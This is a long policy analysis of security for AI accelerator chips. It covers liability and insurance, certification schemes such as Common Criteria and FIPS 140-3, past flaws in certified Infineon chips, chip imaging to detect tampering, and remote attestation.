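- People can claim for lost or corrupted data, unless they used it for professional purposes.
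- Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses.

A court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore expose a chip maker to claims as well as fines. The presumption would help victims, who could rarely prove what went wrong inside a chip.

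Hastings (2023), in *The Economics of Hardware Security*, doubts that it makes sense to hold makers liable for vulnerabilities found after a sale, especially when the type of attack was previously unknown. He gives Spectre as an example. The directive partly addresses this concern by generally excusing makers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This protects makers from unfair claims but leaves victims of new attacks without compensation.

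The directive will probably matter little for AI accelerators. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, not for purely financial losses. An AI company whose model was stolen would have to rely on its contract. The directive gives much stronger incentives to makers of chips for door locks or heating systems, where a hacked device can injure someone.

### What insurance prices can do

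An insurer that charges less for better security gives the buyer part of the benefit in advance. Suppose a company with 2,000 accelerators has a 2% chance each year of an insured loss of $50 million, and secure chips would halve that chance. Expected claims would fall by $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million over five years. Secure chips would cost an extra $725 each, or $1.45 million in total, so a discount that reflected the lower risk would more than cover the extra cost.

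The insurer can offer that discount only if it knows that the protection works and that the customer has switched it on. Remote attestation could provide some of this evidence cheaply. But the insurer counts only the losses it would have to cover. If thieves use a stolen model to attack strangers, neither the company nor its insurer pays unless the law makes the company liable. Insurance therefore cannot replace liability for harm to outsiders, though it can turn a small risk of a large claim into a yearly premium that managers notice.

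Cyber insurance currently covers only a small share of losses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2026), puts American cyber insurance claims at about $3 billion in 2023. It compares this with a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. Even if losses had not grown since then, claims would equal only about 3 to 5% of them. FDD also finds that insurers' checks on customers fall short of what policymakers hoped. One difficulty is that a single flaw can affect many customers at once, and a flaw in a widely used chip would be an extreme case.

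*Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) modelled insurers as advisers who tell companies how much to spend on security. It found that such insurers were unlikely to coordinate companies' spending as policymakers hoped and could reduce total spending.

### Mandatory minimums compared with insurance

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) compares the two policies in a simulation of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The simulation starts with 50 criminal groups, 5,000 companies and 200 insurers, and takes many of its figures from industry reports. In each round, each company spends on security, buys insurance or does neither, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

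The share of attacks that a company stops is

*p* = erf(25*x*),

where *x* is its security spending as a share of its wealth, and erf is a standard mathematical function that rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. Spending 1% stops 28% of attacks, 2% stops 52% and 5% stops 92%. An attack brings in (1 − *p*) times the ransom on average and costs the criminals 0.857*p* times the ransom. By these formulas, attacks stop paying once companies block more than about 54% of them.

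| Policy | Result for the companies |
|---|---|
| No rule | They lose everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
| Minimum spending of 1% per round | They lose everything, mostly to security spending |
| Minimum spending of 2% per round | Attacks stop, and they keep a sizeable share of their wealth |
| Compulsory insurance | They lose everything |
| Insurance sold without profit | More of them buy it, but losses hardly change |

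With the 2% minimum, companies spent less on security in total than with the 1% minimum. Their defences improved within about ten rounds, before the criminals were rich enough to keep attacking. With the 1% minimum, criminals survived by robbing small, poorly protected companies and eventually ruined the strong ones too. A company deciding alone ignores that its ransom will pay for attacks on others. Insurance did not solve this, because companies bought it instead of doing nothing, and the criminals' incentives stayed the same.

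The simulation supports a minimum in principle, but the 2% figure is not a sound basis for a law. In most runs, companies could not earn new wealth. When their wealth grew by 1% or more per round, they outgrew their losses even with almost no security. In Hastings's 2023 model, with rougher assumptions, the best minimum was 20 to 40% of companies' assets. *COMMAND* (2022) found that a mandate helped in only slightly more than a third of its simulations, though it argued that the real world very probably falls within that third.

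The comparison may also be biased against insurance, because the simulated insurers do not write exclusions into their policies and so cannot refuse to pay a customer who failed to use a secure chip. None of these models tests a particular chip feature, because they represent security only as an amount of money.

### Ceilings and small firms

Chip makers may do no more than the minimum the law requires, because once a chip complies, they get no further legal benefit from making it safer. A standard written for today's attacks may also be out of date before the chip wears out. EU member states cannot add their own cybersecurity requirements for the sale of products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, but public and private buyers can still demand more. For example, a procurement rule could require memory protection or attestation.

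Hastings replies that without a security minimum, makers compete by leaving security out, because buyers notice a slow chip more easily than an unsafe one. In his experiments, the average user valued a 10% loss of performance at about two dollars a day. A maker that accepts such a loss for security may therefore lose customers to a faster, less secure rival. Requiring every maker to accept the same loss would remove that rival's advantage.

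To keep a minimum security standard from locking in current technology, Hastings proposes requiring each device to devote a fixed share of its resources, such as processor time, to security. Makers would choose the defences and compete to offer the most protection within that share. He trained a small neural network that accurately estimated how much two defences slowed a processor, using the processor's own performance counters. But the rule could penalise good engineering. Apple, for example, would have to use the processor time it saved by making memory tagging efficient on other security measures. Hastings expects makers to add more defences, which is plausible only if useful ones remain.

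Small firms have a stronger complaint, because they spread the cost of assessment over fewer chips. Suppose an independent assessment costs $200,000. A company that sells 200 million microcontrollers pays a tenth of a cent per chip, while one that sells 200,000 pays $1, or half the price of a $2 chip. The Act offers smaller companies some help, including technical support and an exemption for small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Hastings suggests grants and workshops. None of these measures removes the disadvantage, so governments should reserve independent assessment for chips whose failure would do serious harm.

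In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reviewed how seven American security regimes work in practice, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a successful regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and the power to enforce the rules. When one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security. They also recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity.

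By this test, the EU has strong enforcement powers on paper, but its detailed requirements are unfinished and it will rely heavily on makers' own assessments. Mitch and colleagues judge that government-enforced standards would achieve the most security among AI developers but also impose the heaviest burden. They expect rules that apply only to government suppliers to achieve less, because companies can choose not to be suppliers.

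The burden on small firms is a weaker objection for AI accelerators than for microcontrollers, because a few large companies sell most accelerators. A $200,000 assessment spread over two million chips would add ten cents to each. The greater concern is that a minimum standard designed for ordinary products would not stop a government-backed thief or a smuggler with physical access. A stricter class for accelerators would address this, with a lower-cost route for start-ups that sell only a few thousand chips.

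## Certifying chip designs across countries

Few buyers or regulators can test a chip themselves, so purchasing rules and product laws often rely on certification, a formal finding by an accredited body that a product meets a written security standard. Certification has long been routine for the chips in bank cards and passports but is still rare for AI accelerators.

### One chip's route to a certificate

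Infineon, a German chip maker, sells a family of security controllers that hold secret keys in products such as smart cards. It had the family certified under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. The certificates appear in sec-certs, a database run by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic.

The maker first writes a Security Target, which lists the attacks the chip should resist and the parts of it that the evaluators will examine. Most makers start from a protection profile, a template of requirements for one type of product. Makers can make the evaluation easier by leaving things out of the Security Target. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera that was certified on the assumption that nobody could connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably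 never tested attacks from there.

The maker then hires an accredited laboratory, in this case TÜV Informationstechnik. Evaluators read the design documents, test the chip's functions and try to break it. For a security controller, they probe the circuits, measure power use while the chip handles keys, and disturb the chip to cause errors. They also visit the chip's design and manufacturing sites to check who can access the design files and keys. One site audit can cover several chips, and certifiers such as the Dutch company TrustCB also certify sites separately (*EUCC Certificates*, 2025).

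The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thorough the evaluation was. At EAL2, the laboratory assumes an attacker with basic skills and equipment. At EAL6, the level the Infineon family reached, it assumes a highly capable attacker. The laboratory sends its report to a certification body, here Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which reviews the work and issues the certificate. The public can read the Security Target and a summary, but the full laboratory report stays confidential.

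Other companies then build on the certified chip. A passport maker, for example, adds an operating system and an application, and the laboratory that evaluates the combination reuses the chip's results. Because a weakness in the chip can undermine everything built on it, the German and Dutch certifiers require the oldest certificate in such a stack to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Smart cards account for 32% of all Common Criteria certificates, according to *Chain of trust* (2024).

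Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University told Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, that a certificate is a promise about the maker's claims and the evaluation process, not about the product's overall security. It also covers only one version in one configuration. In *SoK*, a study of failed evaluations, Patel (2026), a former evaluator, points out that when the maker releases a security patch, users must either keep the certified version with its known flaw or install a safer version that has no certificate. Makers can get small changes approved through a shorter maintenance process, but attackers usually move faster. Larger changes need a new evaluation, and certificates normally expire after five years.

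### Fees, time and queues

A Common Criteria evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Janovsky and colleagues. For validation under FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic modules, the consultancy ABI Research estimates in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* a total of 18 to 30 months and more than $200,000, including the laboratory's and consultants' fees. NIST also charges for its own review, and its fee rules cover some updates, including those that fix a published vulnerability.

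Much of the time in certification is spent waiting. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs records the progress of one Intel module after its laboratory had finished testing. Of the 341 days before the final stage, the module spent 250 (73%) waiting for a reviewer. The review took 50 days, the laboratory spent 40 days answering comments, and NIST needed one more day.

Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules at the government stage in September 2025 and another 243 still in laboratories. He estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. It had issued seven validations in August and September, and at that rate, clearing the 236 modules would have taken more than five years. The true backlog may have been larger, because inclusion on NIST's *Modules In Process* list is voluntary.

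NIST has tried to shorten the queue by checking less, including by issuing interim certificates after a less rigorous review. atsec considered the queue much improved by the end of 2024, but Lawlor found that the certificates had not significantly shortened the wait. By October 2025, the programme planned to review only selected aspects of some simple modules and hoped to eliminate the queue by mid-2026. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reported in May that the backlog was shrinking, though Archer's company sells validated modules and so has an incentive to be optimistic.

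For an AI accelerator that sells in the millions, the delay from certification matters far more than the fee. Nvidia brings out a new generation roughly every year, so a certificate might arrive after customers have moved on to the next chip. Designers could avoid some of this delay by certifying a root of trust once and using it unchanged in several generations.

### Who accepts which certificate

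The main schemes differ in what they test and in how far their results travel.

| Scheme | What evaluators test | Who accepts the result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The maker's claims about one version of a product | More than 30 countries, but only up to a limited level |
| EUCC | The same, graded "substantial" or "high" | All EU countries |
| FIPS 140-3 | The module that performs encryption, at one of four levels | The US and Canadian governments |
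| SESIP and PSA Certified | Chips and software for connected devices, in limited time | Device makers and other buyers who choose to |
| Open Compute Project reviews | Firmware for data-centre hardware | Cloud operators who choose to |

Countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept each other's certificates, but full recognition normally stops at EAL2. Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* page explains that recognition can extend to EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, written jointly by experts from several countries. Members treat any other certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2. A member outside Europe therefore only has to recognize Infineon's EAL6 controller at EAL2, although it can choose to trust the German evaluation.

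The limit excludes the tests that matter most for a chip in an attacker's hands. Physical attacks depend on the evaluators' experience and equipment, so one country cannot easily tell whether another's laboratory did them well. European countries partly solved this by agreeing on attack methods for smart cards and similar devices and recognising each other's high-level certificates. The EU's scheme, EUCC, builds on that agreement. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes documents that specify evaluation methods and tools, and certifiers that issue "high" certificates must be reviewed by their peers every five years.

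France issued the first two EUCC certificates in April 2025, and ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* register has since grown to at least 112. Digital Watch's *European Commission launches EU cybersecurity certification scheme for ICT products* reports that Europe already had half of the world's Common Criteria laboratories and issued more than 60% of the roughly 350 certificates awarded each year. According to atsec, makers who want an EUCC certificate must commit to security updates and monitor published vulnerabilities, and may lose the certificate if they don't.

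The United States, by contrast, has dropped assurance levels from its Common Criteria scheme and requires a product to match an approved profile exactly. This makes results easier to compare, but it also means that a European EAL6 certificate is not enough by itself to put a chip on the American approved list.

Lighter schemes cost less because they limit the evaluators' time. At the lowest level of PSA Certified, which Arm and several laboratories founded, the maker answers a questionnaire and a laboratory checks the answers. Higher levels also test resistance to software attacks, and then to physical ones. SESIP, a similar method, ranges from self-assessment to tests close to those for smart cards. Either could suit a $2 microcontroller whose sales could never cover the cost of a full evaluation.

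The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data centres, began its firmware reviews in 2023. The maker picks a reviewer from an approved list. The reviewer examines the firmware and publishes a short report that lists any unrepaired flaws and includes a fingerprint of the exact version. A cloud operator can compare that fingerprint with the one in a chip's attestation to confirm that the chip runs the reviewed firmware. Patel wants certified products to have a similar check, because administrators often cannot tell whether a device is still in its certified configuration. However, a firmware review reveals little about whether the circuits resist a physical attack.

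### The missing profile for AI accelerators

AI accelerators appear to have no certified protection profile. The product types in ENISA's register include smart-card controllers, operating systems, smart meter gateways and a system for identifying waste containers, but not accelerators. Without a profile, a maker could still write its own Security Target, but it would then choose its own tests, and buyers could not easily compare its chip with a rival's.

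Phones offer a partial model. In April 2024, the Dutch scheme certified the security processor inside Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone chip at EAL5, after testing it against highly capable attackers. The evaluation did not cover the rest of the chip. An accelerator maker could have a root of trust certified in the same way, and BSI has already certified a profile for secure subsystems inside larger chips. A certificate for the root of trust would give good evidence about the keys, but not about the encrypted memory or the links between accelerators, which carry the data customers want to protect.

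A profile for the whole accelerator would have to combine parts of several schemes and add tests of its own.

| Function | Closest existing check | What a new profile would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and start-up checks | Common Criteria for a secure subsystem | Attacks through the rest of the chip |
| Encryption | FIPS 140-3 | Evidence that no protected data bypasses it |
| Attestation | Open Compute Project firmware reviews | A list of every component that the signed report must cover |
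| Location checks and metering | None | Attempts by the chip's owner to fake the result |
| Sealed enclosure | The highest level of FIPS 140-3 | Cooling for over 1,000 watts, and attackers with a state's budget |

O'Gara and colleagues add that a mechanism must work across varied chip designs and network layouts. A profile should therefore specify results, such as how accurate a location check must be, and let designers choose the circuits.

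None of the standards now in preparation, including the EU and NIST drafts described earlier, would cover all of this. The standards that the White House proposed for high-security AI data centres could fit best, but they would start as US standards for data centres in the US.

Chip makers, cloud operators and governments could instead write a collaborative profile under Common Criteria. Member countries would recognise the resulting certificates up to EAL4. EAL4 is probably enough for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest operator's software, but it does not normally include tests of whether a chip can resist a state that can spend months attacking it. Governments that want to rely on accelerators to enforce export rules or a treaty would need a separate agreement for the physical tests, much as Europe has for smart cards.

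### Flaws in certified chips

In 2017, researchers including a team from Masaryk University revealed that a software library in Infineon security chips generated weak keys. An attacker who knew the public half of a key could often work out the secret half. The library had been in use since at least 2012, and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards relied on it.

Janovsky and colleagues later matched the flaw to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those 16. A reference does not prove that a product used the faulty part, so the total of 135 is better read as the number of certificates that needed checking. A simple text search of the official website for the library's version number found only 32 certificates.

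These links between certificates matter in an emergency. In June 2017 an Austrian company reported the problem in a notice that went to all EU members. The notice named two products that a company had built on the faulty chip, but it did not mention Infineon. Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before elections in which people could use them to vote online.

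The second flaw lasted longer, going unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. In 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, showed that Infineon's library leaked information about secret keys through tiny differences in timing. An attacker needed expensive equipment and physical access, but a few minutes of measurements were enough to copy the key from a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in securely. NinjaLab believes that every Infineon security controller with the library was vulnerable.

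Infineon had a patch, but it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when Roche published, as far as NinjaLab knew. BSI later issued three new certificates for Trusted Platform Modules with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI told heise online that some products could be updated, but owners of others might have to manage the risk.

The 80 evaluations provided much less protection than you would expect from so many. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it was less than 2%. Either each evaluation had a far smaller chance, or they tended to miss the same flaws. The second explanation is plausible because evaluators reuse earlier results and follow the same lists of known attacks. Adding more evaluations of the same kind would therefore help less than giving the design to people who work differently.

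Other certified products have a mixed security record. Janovsky and colleagues linked published vulnerabilities to 5% of products with active certificates (88 of 1,631) and 7% of those with archived certificates (274 of 3,725). They matched products to vulnerabilities automatically, and in a check of 100 certificates, 89% of the matches were correct. The true numbers are probably higher, since many flaws never enter the public database they used. They left smart cards out of the detailed analysis because makers rarely report smart card flaws to that database.

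About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification. The rest were already public, but the laboratory did not necessarily miss them, because the maker may have patched the product first. In one case, however, a maker did not fix three already public flaws until three years after certification. Other makers argued that a flaw lay outside the part of the product the laboratory had examined, and kept their detailed reasoning confidential.

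Flaws in products with higher assurance levels tended to be less severe (a correlation of −0.28), but there were hardly fewer of them. This is some evidence that thorough evaluation prevents the worst mistakes, but it could also mean that more careful companies apply for higher levels.

### Vendors who choose their laboratory

The maker usually chooses and pays the laboratory. Suppose a strict laboratory has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, a lenient one has a 10% chance, and fixing the flaw before launch costs the maker $2 million. Choosing the lenient laboratory saves the maker $400,000 on average, twice the price of a $200,000 evaluation. The maker would prefer the strict one only if it expected a missed flaw to cost more than $2 million later in recalls, lost customers and legal claims. Strong liability rules can therefore make laboratories stricter without regulating them directly.

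Patel argues that the pressure is greatest where evaluators have the most discretion. A rule can specify exactly how to test an encryption setting, but not how to find an unknown flaw, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. His example is a certified device for entering card PINs, which researchers defeated by making a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside.

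Certification bodies are supposed to catch weak evaluations by laboratories, and a laboratory that they stop trusting could lose its accreditation. But they read the laboratory's report and seldom repeat its tests. Sometimes one company both evaluates and certifies a product, as Applus+ Laboratories did for wireless network equipment that received an EUCC certificate at the "substantial" level on 30 June 2026. Accreditation rules require different people to evaluate the product and decide on the certificate, but they may work for the same company, which wants the customer's repeat business.

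### Evaluators from rival states

New H3C, a Chinese company, made that equipment. Chinese firms often use European evaluators. Huawei, for example, has Common Criteria certificates from the Netherlands and Spain for its databases, and its routers appear in ENISA's register. The certificates help these firms compete for customers who ask for certification, but they do not oblige any government to buy Chinese equipment, and many governments restrict Huawei despite its certificates.

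China has not joined the recognition arrangement. It has adopted the text of Common Criteria as a national standard, but its own bodies carry out the evaluations. One of them, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, also publishes the list of "secure and reliable" processors for government buyers. Encryption products go through a separate Chinese scheme that favours Chinese algorithms. A foreign chip with an EAL6 certificate would therefore have to be evaluated from scratch in China, and a Chinese certificate is not formally recognised in Europe or the United States.

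In 2008 China announced compulsory certification for 13 types of security product. Foreign governments and companies objected, partly because makers might have to hand over source code. China postponed the rule and, from May 2010, applied it only to government purchases. In May 2025 the US communications regulator voted to stop recognising laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control, including Chinese ones. Those laboratories test radio equipment, not the security of chips, but the same distrust would affect the certification of accelerators.

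Both sides have reason to worry that a laboratory under a rival's control could deliberately overlook a back door, or find an accidental flaw and report it to an intelligence agency instead of the maker. Since 2021, China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the government within two days. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret for its own use. Each state can also use these suspicions as an excuse to favour its own industry.

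### Making certificates more trustworthy

The simplest reform would have makers pay into a common fund and the certification body assign laboratories at random, so that makers no longer choose the laboratory they pay. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

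Chip evaluations are harder to check than measurements of chimney emissions, because a second laboratory may miss the same unknown flaw as the first. A certification body could still measure each laboratory's skill by secretly planting known flaws in sample chips. Repeating a tenth of the world's roughly 350 annual evaluations, at $200,000 each, would cost about $7 million a year, or $20,000 per certificate issued. Longer waits for certification would be harder on chip makers than this expense, so the programme would also need more staff to prevent delays.

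Governments could also jointly fund a laboratory equipped to test accelerators against physical attacks, and each could send its own staff to watch the tests. This would work best among allies, for whom the main obstacles are cost and a lack of skill. It would not persuade a government that suspects the host country of bugging the building or choosing which chips are tested.

An open design reduces the need to trust any one laboratory. Evaluators in Beijing, Brussels and Washington could all study the circuit description of OpenTitan, repeat the published tests and compare results. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that laboratories evaluating closed products automate at least some tests, use openly available tools and publish the results, because outsiders currently cannot repeat an evaluation. But makers would resist publishing details of an unpatched attack, and Nvidia is unlikely to open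 the design of a whole accelerator.

Rival states could examine each other's chips directly. Chinese and American evaluators each have a strong incentive to find back doors in the other country's chips. If neither could find a problem in a chip, countries such as Brazil or Indonesia would have better evidence that it is secure than either evaluator could provide alone. Evaluators also have an incentive to reject a rival's chip even when it is good, so one who reports a flaw should have to provide a demonstration that others can repeat.

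Two precedents are useful, but neither is encouraging. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where British staff with security clearances examined its equipment. They found serious weaknesses in Huawei's engineering, and their oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. The inspections produced knowledge, but Britain still decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, because American sanctions had forced Huawei to change its chip supply and British officials doubted that they could assess the new equipment.

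Microsoft made a similar offer in the other direction in 2003, when it agreed to let China's evaluation centre inspect the source code of Windows. Twenty years later, the same centre published a list of approved operating systems that included only Chinese products. Even if inspection shows a rival that a product is safe, the rival may still refuse to buy it. Inspection is more promising for a treaty, where both sides want the same chips to report accurately and already have a reason to accept the result.

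Countries that make no accelerators could pool their efforts. Gomes proposes a multilateral body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, which inspects nuclear sites, alongside the regional authorities that would check chips in poorer countries. According to figures he cites, the United States and China host 49 cloud regions with GPUs and all other countries together host 52, which suggests that most governments have little to inspect on their own and could benefit from such groups. But he also cites figures that give the United States about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. That leaves only a tenth for the rest of the world, which suggests that these groups would have limited leverage over chip makers.

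A regional consortium could begin by accepting existing certificates and paying for a few independent tests of the chips its members buy most. Takshashila Institution's *Securing the Electronic Hardware Supply Chain*, an Indian proposal, would set the strictness of checks by how vulnerable a product is and how critical the sector that uses it. Accelerators in a hospital network or power grid would then get stricter checks than those in a university laboratory. The consortium would also have to decide who may see the results, because intelligence agencies in the region could exploit a list of flaws in its members' chips.

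## Checking the chips that are made and installed

A certificate applies to a chip's design. It does not show that the foundry built the design faithfully, that nobody altered the firmware later, or that the chip is still in the data centre that ordered it. Only checks on actual chips can establish these things, and every kind of check can miss some problems.

| Check | What it measures | Who must cooperate | Main gaps | Main cost |
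|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production records | Serial numbers and shipping papers | Makers, shippers and resellers | Forged papers, shell companies | Staff time |
| Imaging | Circuits in a sample of chips | The designer, who supplies the layout | Look-alike circuits, chips outside the sample | Destroyed chips, laboratory time |
| Remote attestation | Firmware and settings | Chip maker and owner | Stolen keys, altered circuits | Very little per check |
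| Location verification | Time taken to reply | Chip maker, owner and server operator | Chips that are switched off or in transit | A network of servers |
| On-site inspection | Chips in a building | Owner and host government | Undeclared sites, events between visits | Inspectors and travel |

### Production records and traceability

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that auditors trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final data centre. The auditor first compares the export licence with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of intended use, then checks these against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. If the invoice lists 2,000 chips but the warehouse logged 1,800, someone has to explain the difference.

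Chip sales are easiest to trace near the start of the supply chain. Nvidia sells through a few server builders and large distributors, but the distributors supply many small resellers around the world. American export law still applies to a foreign reseller, but an American auditor may need the local government's help to see its books. Documents can also be false. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate this check as low in effectiveness and think it would mainly confirm that American companies are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

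Investigators can sometimes trace chips without the sellers' cooperation. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records to map routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached China. Such work can expose a smuggling network, but usually after the chips have arrived. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

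A smuggler can also peel a serial number off one chip and stick it on another. A record is more reliable if it identifies the chip by something in the silicon, such as a secret key or the tiny manufacturing differences that distinguish one chip from the next. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists proposals to enter such physical fingerprints in a ledger shared along the supply chain. A shared ledger makes it hard to change an old entry unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the entry was accurate in the first place.

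### Imaging chips in a laboratory

Even perfect records would not reveal a circuit that somebody at the foundry had changed. To find such a change, a laboratory has to compare the finished chip with its layout. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023) tested how well this works on four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean finer circuits).

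The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one group altered the design files instead, creating ten differences per chip. Four looked as if someone had added a logic cell to the chip, and six as if someone had swapped one cell for another. Logic cells are the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. A second group, which did not know where the differences were, milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared every cell with the design.

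| Generation | Cells examined | Differences found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 differences and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. The three they missed were all swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. In Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers say that a single speck can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres, and that a clean room and a specialised microscope would help.

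*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* later analysed the same pictures with a better method and found all the original differences. But it also found that some cells with different functions look the same in such pictures, most often at 28 nanometres. Better software cannot tell these cells apart. Designers of high-security chips can avoid using them with little effect on area or speed, but they have to do so before sending the design to the foundry.

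AI accelerators are much harder to check this way. The areas photographed in 2023 measured one to two square millimetres, while the main chip of an H100 measures about 800. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need nearly 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to photograph it. The H100's circuits are also much finer, so they would need sharper pictures. A root of trust the size of Caliptra, a quarter of a square millimetre, would take only about nine hours at the same speed. A laboratory could therefore check all of the security circuits and sample patches of the rest, though an attacker who knew this would hide the change outside the security circuits.

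X-rays might eventually make it possible to inspect a chip without destroying it. *BeST* (2026) used a particle accelerator in Hamburg to image part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller in three dimensions, with picture elements 8.8 nanometres wide. The researchers still had to thin the chip from the back. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) did not use a particle accelerator and took just over ten hours to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip, the volume of a cube about 11 micrometres on each side. It estimates that two hours would have been enough for similar quality. Even at that speed, imaging a whole accelerator chip would take too long to be practical.

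### How many chips to destroy

Because the practical methods destroy the chip, a laboratory can examine only a sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips in a large batch has been altered and that the laboratory recognises an altered chip with probability *d*. A randomly chosen chip then reveals the problem with probability *fd*, and *n* chips all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample needed for 95% confidence:

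*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *fd*).

| Altered chips (*f*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Chips needed | Value at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | $9 million |
| 1% | 90% | 332 | $10 million |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | $90 million |

The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Destroying 299 of two million accelerators adds about $4.50 to the cost of each, and destroying 2,995 adds $45. The laboratory work would be an additional cost.

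Sampling works best against large-scale tampering. If someone alters the masks, every chip made with them has the same change, so testing a few samples is enough. But if an attacker alters only 100 chips out of two million, the laboratory would need to destroy about 60,000 of them, worth $1.8 billion. A buyer who fears a targeted attack would do better to pick chips at random from a distributor's general stock, so that an attacker cannot know in advance which ones to alter.

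The formula also assumes that the laboratory has an independent chance of noticing the change on each chip. If it misses a change because two cells look alike, it will miss the same change on every other chip, however many it inspects. Inspecting more chips does help when dust causes the miss, because dust rarely lands in the same place twice.

The inspector should choose the samples, and do so after packaging, because a maker that picked its own could hand over clean ones. The designer also has to disclose the layout, which is among its most valuable secrets.

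### Attestation in operation

Remote attestation can cover every chip that is switched on, without destroying any. The chain of trust starts at the factory, where each chip receives or generates a secret key and the maker signs a certificate that links the matching public key to that chip. To check a chip, the checker sends it a random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprints of its firmware and settings. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old report. The checker then verifies the signature, compares the fingerprints with the approved values, and confirms that the maker has not cancelled any of the certificates.

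The process is automatic, so a data centre could repeat it every hour at almost no cost. It requires the owner to leave the feature on and the maker to keep publishing approved values. Nvidia runs a service that does the checking. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that the service checks the firmware and whether confidential computing is on, but not where the chip is.

These checks depend on how the vendor handles its keys. If a thief copies one chip's key, the vendor can cancel that chip's certificate. But a thief who steals the vendor's signing key can create valid certificates for any number of nonexistent chips, and cancelling that key would also invalidate the certificates of all the genuine chips it signed. A vendor can limit the damage by using a different signing key for each batch, keeping those keys on machines with no network connection, and having each chip generate its own secret so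 that no factory computer holds a copy. Customers usually have to trust that the vendor does these things.

Attackers with physical access have also defeated deployed systems of this kind, and some of them were researchers with small budgets. An attestation is therefore weaker evidence if the chip is in a hostile owner's building than if it is in a guarded one.

A customer can get some evidence of which chip it is renting without the vendor's keys. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, wrote a program that a customer can run on a rented accelerator. It measures how long each group of processing units takes to read different parts of the memory, and these times form a pattern specific to the chip. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. The program distinguished two Blackwell cards every time, and it identified a B200 by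 the slight extra delay between the two pieces of silicon inside it.

However, the two Blackwell cards were different models. A cheating provider is more likely to substitute another card of the same model. This study did not test that case, though earlier research suggests that such cards can be told apart. The program also does not provide information about the firmware. It is most useful to someone who rents from a reseller and wants to check that the machine is the one advertised.

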